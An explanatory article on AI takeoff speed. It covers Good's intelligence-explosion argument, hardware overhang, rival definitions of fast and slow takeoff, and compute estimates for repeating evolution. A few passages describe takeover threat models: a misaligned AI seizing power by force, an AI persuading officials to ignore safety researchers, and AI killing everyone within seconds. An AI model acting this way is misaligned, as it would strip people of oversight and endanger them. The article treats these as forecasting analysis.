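# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and how far hardware growth sets the pace

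## Human-level AI, takeoff and computing power

AI takeoff is the period between the first AI that roughly matches people and AI that far surpasses them. Nobody knows how long it would last, and guesses range from days to decades. A longer takeoff would give people more time to notice that something had gone wrong and respond. Much of the disagreement is about how much computing hardware such an AI would need, and how far better software could reduce that need.

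"Human-level AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive work of interest. "Superintelligence" means AI that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all cognitive work. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make "greatly" more precise in *The Singularity* (2010), which asked for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He used plain "AI" for a machine as intelligent as an average person, a lower bar than human-level AI as defined here. These definitions assume a single scale of intelligence along which machines advance evenly, which Chalmers admits is a simplification. Real systems have uneven abilities, and an AI could be superhuman at mathematics long before it could do the rest of a mathematician's weekly work.

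Authors also disagree about when takeoff starts and ends. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which made the word "takeoff" standard, it runs from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy concentrates on an earlier period, from AI that is still below human level but already hugely consequential to AI that can do practically any cognitive task. So two people can agree that "takeoff will take three years" and mean periods that don't overlap.

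### When it starts and how long it lasts

People often confuse two questions about time. One is when human-level AI will arrive, and researchers call a forecast of that a "timeline". The other is how fast AI will advance after that, which is called takeoff speed. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2090 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI next year and superintelligence only after thirty more years of slow work.

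Chalmers gave each question its own premise. Human-level AI comes "before long" (within centuries), AI beyond any human comes "soon after" that (within decades), and superintelligence comes "soon after" that (again within decades). He thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess for the two later steps. He was much more cautious about when human-level AI would arrive, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised if it came within three decades.

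Predictions of when takeoff will start have a poor record, and Chalmers lists several. The statistician I. J. Good expected a machine far beyond human intelligence by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 2021, an estimate he later disowned. These misses are a reason to doubt the forecasters' timelines, but they are very weak evidence about how long takeoff would last once it began.

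The forecast date also depends heavily on which milestone is meant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two milestones sound nearly alike. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question one year before. By early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing trends were in the 2030s.

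### Good's argument

The idea that takeoff might be very quick goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

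Chalmers spells out the steps. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. Humans were able to design this machine, and it can design better machines than they can, so it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to whatever it designs. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Good left this repetition implicit. Ord writes it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

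The first step of Good's argument is hard to fault, but he assumes that the later steps will also bring large gains. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than the one before it, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly, and Good gave no reason to expect them. Thorstad (2024) makes a general version of this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that defenders of the idea rely on assumptions about growth that they have not supported.

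Good's argument also contains no clock. One round of design could take an afternoon or ten years, and the argument would read the same. (Mathematical models of self-improvement try to supply both missing pieces, the size of the gains and the time per round.)

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes Good as saying that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit this condition when they quote Good, as Chalmers does. Good still favoured building such a machine early, and thought human survival depended on it.

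In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. This current definition concerns speed rather than unlimited growth, so an explosion could end well short of any physical limit. They judge that AI's help with research has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

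### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a computer performs it, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Confusing the two can throw an estimate off by a factor of millions.

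The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A computer that sustained 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to do this. A computer a hundred times slower would need about sixteen years.

Computing power tends to grow by multiplication, so people measure its growth in doublings or in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.32 doublings. Something that doubles every two years therefore grows tenfold in about 6.6 years. In a century it doubles fifty times, which is about fifteen orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

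Moore's law, the most famous of these doublings, is strictly the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the name is also used loosely for the regular doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys. The loose sense is usually the one that matters for AI, because it describes how much computation a research budget can buy. Growth in computing power per dollar also began before the chip was invented. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted the computing power of $1,000 worth of machine back to the mechanical calculators of 1900.

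### Chips, money and software

AI progress has three sources: better chips, more money spent on chips, and better software.

The amount of physical computation used in training depends on spending and on how much performance each dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and that the cost of training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year. Together these give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth above, though some of that match is luck because the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, so Moore's law, in either sense, explains only a minor part of it. Spending can't keep growing this fast indefinitely, because it is limited by the size of the economy.

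As algorithms, data and training techniques improve, a model needs less computation to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks this reduction, usually described as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer can get the same result with half as many chips, which is much the same as owning twice as many. Researchers therefore often multiply physical computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year, and call the product "effective compute".

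These sources take effect at different speeds. By Epoch AI's figures, a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and new chips need factories. A better training method can be used the day someone finds it, which Chan and colleagues give as a reason to watch software most closely. For the same reason, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes seriously an explosion without any new hardware, in which AI systems keep finding ways to get more out of existing chips.

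### Training a model and running it

Developers use computing power both to train AI models and to run them. To train a model, they pass enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. A big training run can take three months or more, but it doesn't need to be repeated for each user. To run the finished model, they need only enough computing power for each copy to do its work from one second to the next.

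In 1998, Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the value of copying learned skills from one machine to another. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning, so that every copy would be "born" fully educated. People can't copy skills this way, so each new surgeon has to go through medical school.

Training a model can take far more computing power than running it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one copy of a human-level model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to work at human speed. The 10²⁰ FLOP/s computer described earlier could then run 100,000 copies on the day it finished training the model. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does research at expert level, if running it takes about as much computing power as running today's models, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent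 of at least millions of top human researchers. Such developers now employ thousands. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Training costs thus bear mostly on when human-level AI arrives. Running costs bear on how much work it can do in its first week.

### Why hardware entered the debate

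Many of AI's founders considered hardware a secondary problem. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too weak to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". McCarthy still held this view half a century later, writing in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them.

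Moravec thought nearly the reverse, and supported his view with a calculation. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of about a million points. Robot vision programs of the 1990s took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

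An obvious objection is that computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990 while AI mostly disappointed. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, replied that AI researchers didn't benefit from the improvement. Their machines cost $10 million in the mid-1960s and $10,000 in the late 1980s, so budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper, and a typical AI program had the same computing power throughout. Chess was the exception, because big computer companies lent their hardware to it, and chess programs improved steadily until they reached the world championship. McCarthy's position has held up less well, since scale has dominated AI progress since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

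The dispute matters for takeoff because each side implies a different amount of spare computing power when human-level AI arrives. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) works through the argument, and *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarizes it. If AI is held back by a lack of computing power, the first human-level system will need about the largest computer anyone can afford. Little will be left over for extra copies, and progress from there can go only as fast as hardware grows. If AI is held back by a missing insight, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for it. By the time they find it, the world may have far more computing power than one human-level AI needs, a surplus called a hardware overhang. The owners of that hardware could immediately run many copies of the AI, or very fast ones. Vinge had already guessed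 in 1993 that the software would come late, after hardware had gone well past the brain.

On this argument, an early arrival of human-level AI goes with a gradual takeoff and a late arrival with a sudden one. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect a late arrival and a smooth takeoff. The link between early arrival and gradual takeoff is weaker than it looked in 2010, because it assumes that the first human-level AI will use more or less all of the computer it runs on. If training takes vastly more computing power than running, a computer just large enough to train that AI could run many copies of it (100,000, on the made-up numbers above). There would then be some overhang even though hardware had been the bottleneck all along.

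## What counts as a fast or a slow takeoff

Writers on AI takeoff use "fast" and "slow" in at least three senses, and the same takeoff can be fast in one sense and slow in another. Nick Bostrom measures speed by elapsed time. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures it by the growth of the world economy, and Tom Davidson by the share of human work that AI could do.

### Three definitions

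Bostrom sorts takeoffs by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The categories don't cover a takeoff that lasts a few weeks. Applying them also requires deciding when human-level AI arrived, which is partly a matter of opinion because machines have uneven abilities.

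In 2018 Christiano proposed a test that avoids this judgement because it doesn't mention AI. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes it next to Bostrom's categories. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year interval in which output doubles. Otherwise it is fast. Christiano expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

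Output that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projects that the world economy will grow by 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1 percent, down from 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). At 3.2 percent a year, output takes 22 years to double.

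A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense means growth about six times as fast as today's, sustained for four years, before even faster growth begins. World output has never grown that fast for that long. Its quickest doubling in Davidson's historical figures took 15 years and ended in 1977. If such a takeoff lasted five or six years in total, Bostrom would call it moderate.

AI Impacts looked for past failures of Christiano's test, meaning times when world output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases, both ancient. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for those millennia are very thin. The industrial revolution passes the test and so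 counts as slow. In Davidson's figures, the doubling that ended in 1820 took 223 years, the next took 83 and the one after that 33, so each of the later two was less than three times as fast as the one before.

The main definition in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff by the number of years from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes much of a plumber's work, such as looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020, so if writing emails took up 2 percent of paid cognitive work time, at average wages, it would count as 2 percent of the total.

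"Readily" means that organisations could adapt their way of working within a year if they made it a priority, and would profit from doing so. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task, so a single system that filled a whole data centre would count as automating almost nothing, however capable it was.

Nobody can measure these percentages directly, as Davidson admits. His period also ends roughly where Bostrom's begins.

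### Speed, jumps and economic effects

A fast takeoff need not involve a jump, or discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above its past trend, and measures its size in years of progress at the old rate. If a test score had been rising by two points a year and one new system raised it by thirty, that would be a fifteen-year discontinuity.

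*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a single trend that keeps getting steeper. Its example is world output over the last 10,000 years, which roughly fits one such curve even though the industrial revolution looks like a sudden jump on a scale of millennia. An AI that improved tenfold every week would have a fast takeoff and no discontinuity. A discontinuous breakthrough could deliver fifteen years of ordinary progress at once and still leave superintelligence forty years away.

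AI's effects on the world can also grow at a different speed from its abilities. Davidson calls the growth in abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth in effects "impact takeoff". If regulation and safety worries kept advanced AI out of most workplaces and then eased over several decades, a fast capabilities takeoff would lead to a slow impact takeoff. A slow capabilities takeoff could also lead to a fast impact takeoff. In his extreme case, regulation prevents almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system suddenly takes power from people by force.

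He thinks impact takeoff probably matters more but is harder to forecast. He measures it by how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent. Average growth over five years last exceeded 5 percent in 1974, so even 5 percent would be unusual (he leaves out recoveries from wars and disasters). At 20 percent, he expects people to be struggling to keep up.

Physical limits are another reason for the two speeds to differ. In Davidson's growth model, if buildings, machines and technology stayed fixed, an unlimited supply of thinking would raise world output only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might therefore raise output by much less than a factor of two.

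### How a slow takeoff can look fast

One complaint about Christiano's test is that the four-year doubling could hardly happen, because AI that starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows very quickly would be too small to notice in the statistics until just before it takes over. Christiano answered with a simple calculation.

Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays fixed at 100.

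| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5, when AI goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. In the four years before that, AI goes from about 1 percent to 100 percent of human output, and the total grows 1.98-fold, just short of doubling. But human output would normally grow too. Growth of about 0.4 percent a year is enough to complete the four-year doubling, and at 3 percent a year the total grows about 2.2-fold, so this takeoff counts as slow.

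Even a slow takeoff wouldn't feel slow to anyone living through it. In year 1, a mild recession could hide AI's entire contribution to growth. Four years later, the economy would have doubled in the previous twelve months. On Davidson's economic measure, growth would take about sixteen months to rise from 5 to 20 percent.

Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow is also sensitive to the assumptions. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces only about half as much as people do. If the human part grows at an ordinary 3 percent a year, the economy has grown only about 1.7-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. By the same arithmetic, the dividing line between slow and fast is AI output growth of about 3.2-fold a year. The difference between 3.1-fold and 3.3-fold growth probably matters little, yet it changes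 the classification.

When Christiano made this calculation, he thought AI's output was actually growing more than threefold a year. He still expected several things to slow the takeoff, above all that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, as when a programmer works with an AI assistant. This would let weak AI raise output early, while people still did the parts it couldn't. A critic replied that the advantage would be small, because a process with even one slow human step can't run much faster than that step.

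Christiano first put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at 30 percent. He later raised it to between 40 and 50 percent, with almost all of that in scenarios close to the line between fast and slow. He gave less than 10 percent to much more abrupt scenarios. He therefore barely counts as a believer in slow takeoff, but he still disagrees enormously with someone who expects the change to take a weekend.

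### Two hard cases

Suppose a laboratory builds human-level AI in January and superintelligence in June, and keeps both to itself. World output grows by 3 percent that year. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff, completed in June. Under Christiano's test, it would not yet count as either fast or slow. If the laboratory then released its inventions and output doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast. If instead a shortage of factories and permits held growth to 20 percent a year for the next four years, and output first doubled within a single year only after that, the takeoff would count as slow.

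By Davidson's definition, takeoff could have ended in January, but only if there were enough chips by then for AI to replace all the world's cognitive workers. Otherwise, it would still be under way months after superintelligence arrived.

The other hard case is 2026. AI has advanced quickly, while world output has grown at its usual pace. On Bostrom's definition, takeoff hasn't begun, unless someone argues that human-level AI is already here. Christiano's test is undecided, since world output hasn't yet doubled within four years or within one. It is unclear whether the period Davidson measures has started. According to Xinhua, the OECD found that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day and that most firms with AI haven't yet reorganised their work around it. But low use is weak evidence here, because Davidson's definition depends on what AI could do after a year of determined effort.

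Some of AI's present effect on growth comes from building it. A new data centre adds to output before any AI does useful work there, and the OECD credits the boom in AI investment with helping the world economy through an energy shock. The OECD also estimates that wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

In the tripling example, AI adds only 0.6 percentage points to a year's growth just over five years before the economy starts to double annually. Ordinary growth today therefore doesn't rule out a takeoff within the decade. It isn't evidence for a sudden one either, because past technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo also took a long time to raise productivity, and firms sometimes became less productive while they reorganised.

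### The dispute over GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the historical check for AI Impacts, thinks it is a mistake to focus on gross domestic product (GDP). He focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, each after some delay. He sees no reason for the two delays to match, and he expects the point of no return to come first.

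He gives several ways this could happen. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for ordinary jobs, but a political faction might gladly pay for its advice. New products need testing and factories, whereas a misaligned AI might only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring a few worried researchers. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so technology that could speed up the economy would never reach it.

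Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. On the figures he used, Britain's population grew by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, about twice the world rate. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the leading countries would be a better measure than world output. Christiano's objection weakens the example, but it also supports part of Kokotajlo's complaint about Christiano's test, which uses world output.

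Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make people hope for one: smaller failures come first, so that people can learn from them; there are many different AI systems and developers; people are alarmed; and the world has already become strange. He accepts that this definition is vague, but prefers it to an exact definition of the wrong thing. Because it is vague, two people could watch the same takeoff and disagree about whether it was slow.

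Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's test for a different reason. In a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he expected growth to remain at an ordinary 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. Growth would then never pass through 3,000 percent a year, or even 30. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, so long as an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days could count as that one-year doubling. If it can't, his scenario contains no doubling of either kind, and Christiano's test can't classify it as fast or slow.

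Yudkowsky expects regulation and habit to keep world output on trend. He argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Similarly, a self-driving car is no use to the economy until officials allow it on the road. He thinks output would leave its trend only when some AI could bypass people altogether.

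If Yudkowsky is right, decades of ordinary growth would not be reassuring. They also wouldn't favor his view over Christiano's, because growth in the tripling example stays ordinary until about three years before output doubles in a single year. Several years of AI-driven growth near 19 percent a year, with people still in charge, would count heavily against Yudkowsky's view.

Measured output can also hide how much AI has changed an economy, because statisticians compare output across years by valuing a basket of goods. Suppose AI makes half of the basket, by cost, ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone. A basket that used to cost $100 now costs $55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket would cost just over $50, and the same money would buy about twice as much. The two outcomes look nearly alike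 on this fixed basket, though an economy with thinking or energy at a ten-thousandth of the old price would be very different from one with either at a tenth.

Even so, output has advantages that the other measures lack. Statistical offices publish output figures regularly, and people can use them without agreeing on what human-level AI is. Davidson points out that output also tends to correlate with military power and technological progress, and that it has grown steadily enough that people could reasonably attribute a sharp acceleration to AI if they saw no other cause. He still gives most weight to measures of capability, partly because economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do.

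Christiano's test also fits the question he cared about most, which was whether very powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Four years of 19 percent growth would be impossible to overlook and would settle the argument in his favor before the first one-year doubling. On this test, a fast takeoff could be confirmed only once the one-year doubling had happened.

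## The computing power needed to repeat evolution

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without a designer. If people had computers fast enough to repeat evolution, they could get human-level AI without first understanding how intelligence works, and its arrival would depend mostly on hardware. By the best-known estimate, reaching the required computing power would take more than a century of Moore's law, in the loose sense. That estimate covers the wait for human-level AI by this route, not how long takeoff would last afterwards.

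### The argument from evolution

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) was impressed by how often evolution had produced clever animals. He pointed out that octopuses and people both descend from something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves, and that the last common ancestor of birds and people was an early reptile. Yet crows often outwit people. He also described a filmed octopus that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl, went back and forth to its lair for a long while, and finally came out and pulled the cork.

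Moravec concluded that if nature has evolved something, designing something equally good can't be impossibly hard. Birds and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, but designers lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. He thought AI researchers had the same problem because their computers were about a million times too slow, and he believed engineers could close that gap in ten years.

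*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of notes from John McCarthy's computer files, disputes this, arguing, as McCarthy usually did, that ideas mattered more than hardware. It adds that even a billion times the processing power might not be enough with the AI ideas of the day.

Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too, before long. People have foresight, which evolution lacks, so they should be much faster. He noted that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. His version doesn't depend on fast hardware. He thought software was the bigger bottleneck, and he considered other routes besides artificial evolution, such as machine learning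 and simulating a brain neuron by neuron.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, noticed that "if evolution could, people can" covers two quite different arguments. Both start in the same way:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.

The next two claims in the argument from problem difficulty are that whatever was not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers, and that engineers will probably solve such a problem before long. The next claim in the argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that produced human intelligence. People could then evolve a human-level AI.

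The trouble with the argument from problem difficulty is that it relies on a general faith in engineers, which needs support from somewhere other than evolution. In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman offered some support, citing fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilization. But someone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that good could also solve problems that had been extremely hard for evolution.

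The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces this faith with a quantity that people can try to estimate.

### Counting neurons

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, in this case programs that act as artificial brains. It scores each one with a test, called a fitness function, then discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best. After enough rounds the population may contain designs that nobody would have thought of.

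Only part of evolution would need to be repeated. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry cells use to store energy, though much of natural selection may have gone into it. Shulman and Bostrom start from the view that the insights relevant to AI are in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. This excludes most organisms that have ever lived. The world today has more than 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, but only about 10¹⁹ insects.

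Testing the candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm. To find out how clever a simulated animal is, the computer has to let its brain develop, learn and act. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many neurons the computer must simulate and for how long, so the number of animals is not the right measure.

Insects make up much of the animal life on land, so Shulman and Bostrom begin with them. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee almost a million, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If all 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Multiplying by ten to include everything else with a brain, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any one time. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people with under 10¹¹ neurons each, so human brains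 held less than a ten-millionth of the total.

To simulate those 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must run a billion times faster than nature. Each second, it must simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neuron-seconds, where a neuron-second is one neuron's activity for one second. The number of operations it must perform per second is 10³⁴ times the number needed to simulate one neuron-second, which depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes.

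| Model of a neuron | FLOP per neuron-second | Speed needed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical model (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed model that divides each neuron into many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Only the upper end matches their inputs. Their least demanding model needs three orders of magnitude less computation than 1,000 FLOP per neuron-second. That is 1 FLOP per neuron-second, which gives a total of 10³⁴ FLOP/s. A total of 10³¹ would require a thousandth of a FLOP per neuron-second, or one operation per neuron about every seventeen minutes. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude twice. The lower end should be about a thousand times higher than the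 published figure.

The choice of neuron model matters far more than this slip, because it can change the estimate by ten orders of magnitude, while the number of neurons is probably uncertain by only a few. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for intelligence. Models that need little computing power are enough if all that matters is roughly when the neuron fires, but not if intelligence also depends on what happens in each branch of the cell.

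### From orders of magnitude to years

The fastest supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote was Japan's K computer, at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s would require an increase of 15 orders of magnitude, and reaching 10⁴⁴ would require 28. Ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, or about two years to double. At that rate, the smaller increase would take about 100 years and the larger about 188.

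Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. This is only just true on their published low estimate, which requires 15 orders of magnitude when a century brings 14.9. Correcting their arithmetic raises the low estimate to 10³⁴. The gap is then 18 orders of magnitude, which would take about 60 doublings, or 121 years, so their conclusion holds by a wider margin.

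Longer runs and more machines help less than one might expect. Running the simulation for ten years instead of one lowers the required speed by one order of magnitude, and using a thousand of the fastest supercomputers instead of one increases the available computing power by three. Shulman and Bostrom allow only a few orders of magnitude for longer runs, more machines and specialized chips combined.

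The figure of 6.7 years is also extrapolated from a recent trend, which may not last for sixty more doublings. The computing power used for AI has lately grown much faster than that trend, mostly because companies are spending more on it.

### A world to evolve in

The calculation covers only brains, but a brain needs something to perceive and act on. Evolution took place in a complete physical world, which a computer would have to simulate.

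How much computing power the simulated world adds depends on how realistic it must be. Simulating every particle is infeasible because it would take vastly more computing power than simulating the brains. Putting the evolving minds into robots would avoid simulating a world, but robots operate in real time. Shulman and Bostrom note that they might therefore take millions of years to repeat the important steps, and that somebody would have to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

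Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary. AI programs often learn in very abstract surroundings, such as simple games or the symbols of a mathematical proof. An artificial world could even work better than nature if its designers selected for abstract reasoning, since natural selection often favored fast reflexes or sharp eyes instead. The tests could also be short, because finding out whether a fly can learn to avoid a bad smell doesn't require simulating its whole life.

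The forecaster Nuño Sempere criticized a later estimate of the same kind, by Ajeya Cotra, for leaving out the environment, which he thought was a serious mistake. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), he suggested that the computing power actually needed could be higher by many orders of magnitude, though he wasn't sure how many. The concern is easiest to see with small animals. Cotra assigns 10,000 FLOP/s to the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm. If simulating its surroundings took a million FLOP/s, which is still very little for a world with any physics in it, the total would be about a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it would go to simulating the surroundings.

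A hundredfold increase in the computing power needed adds two orders of magnitude, or about thirteen years at the old rate of growth, which is small next to the gap of 18 orders. If simulating the world took a billion times as much computing power as simulating the brains, it would add sixty years. Omitting the environment is therefore a real weakness in the estimate, but how much it matters depends on whether general intelligence can develop in a world that takes little computing power to simulate. Sempere's objection doesn't settle that, and Shulman and Bostrom say only that it is plausible.

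### What directed search could save

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and from an engineer's point of view most of the selection was wasted. Cleverer animals often need more food or mature more slowly, so selection can easily go against intelligence. The ability to learn is of little use where an animal will probably die within the month. Much of natural selection went into contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the continuing race between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring, because evolution has no record of what failed before.

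An engineer could avoid much of this. The artificial world could reward intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder. If the population got stuck on a design that couldn't improve, the engineer would notice and change the rules. An engineer could also use far fewer animals, since nobody chose the number of insects on Earth to make the search efficient.

Reductions of this kind multiply. If, for example, a smaller population cut the computation needed by a factor of a million, and short tests in place of whole lives cut it by another factor of a thousand, together they would remove nine orders of magnitude. That is thirty doublings of computing power, or about sixty years of waiting.

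Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the real total saving. They wrote that, as far as anyone knew, it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The table applies each of these savings to their published low end, the recomputed low end and the high end, and counts all waiting times from the K computer.

| Saving | From 10³¹ FLOP/s | From 10³⁴ FLOP/s | From 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
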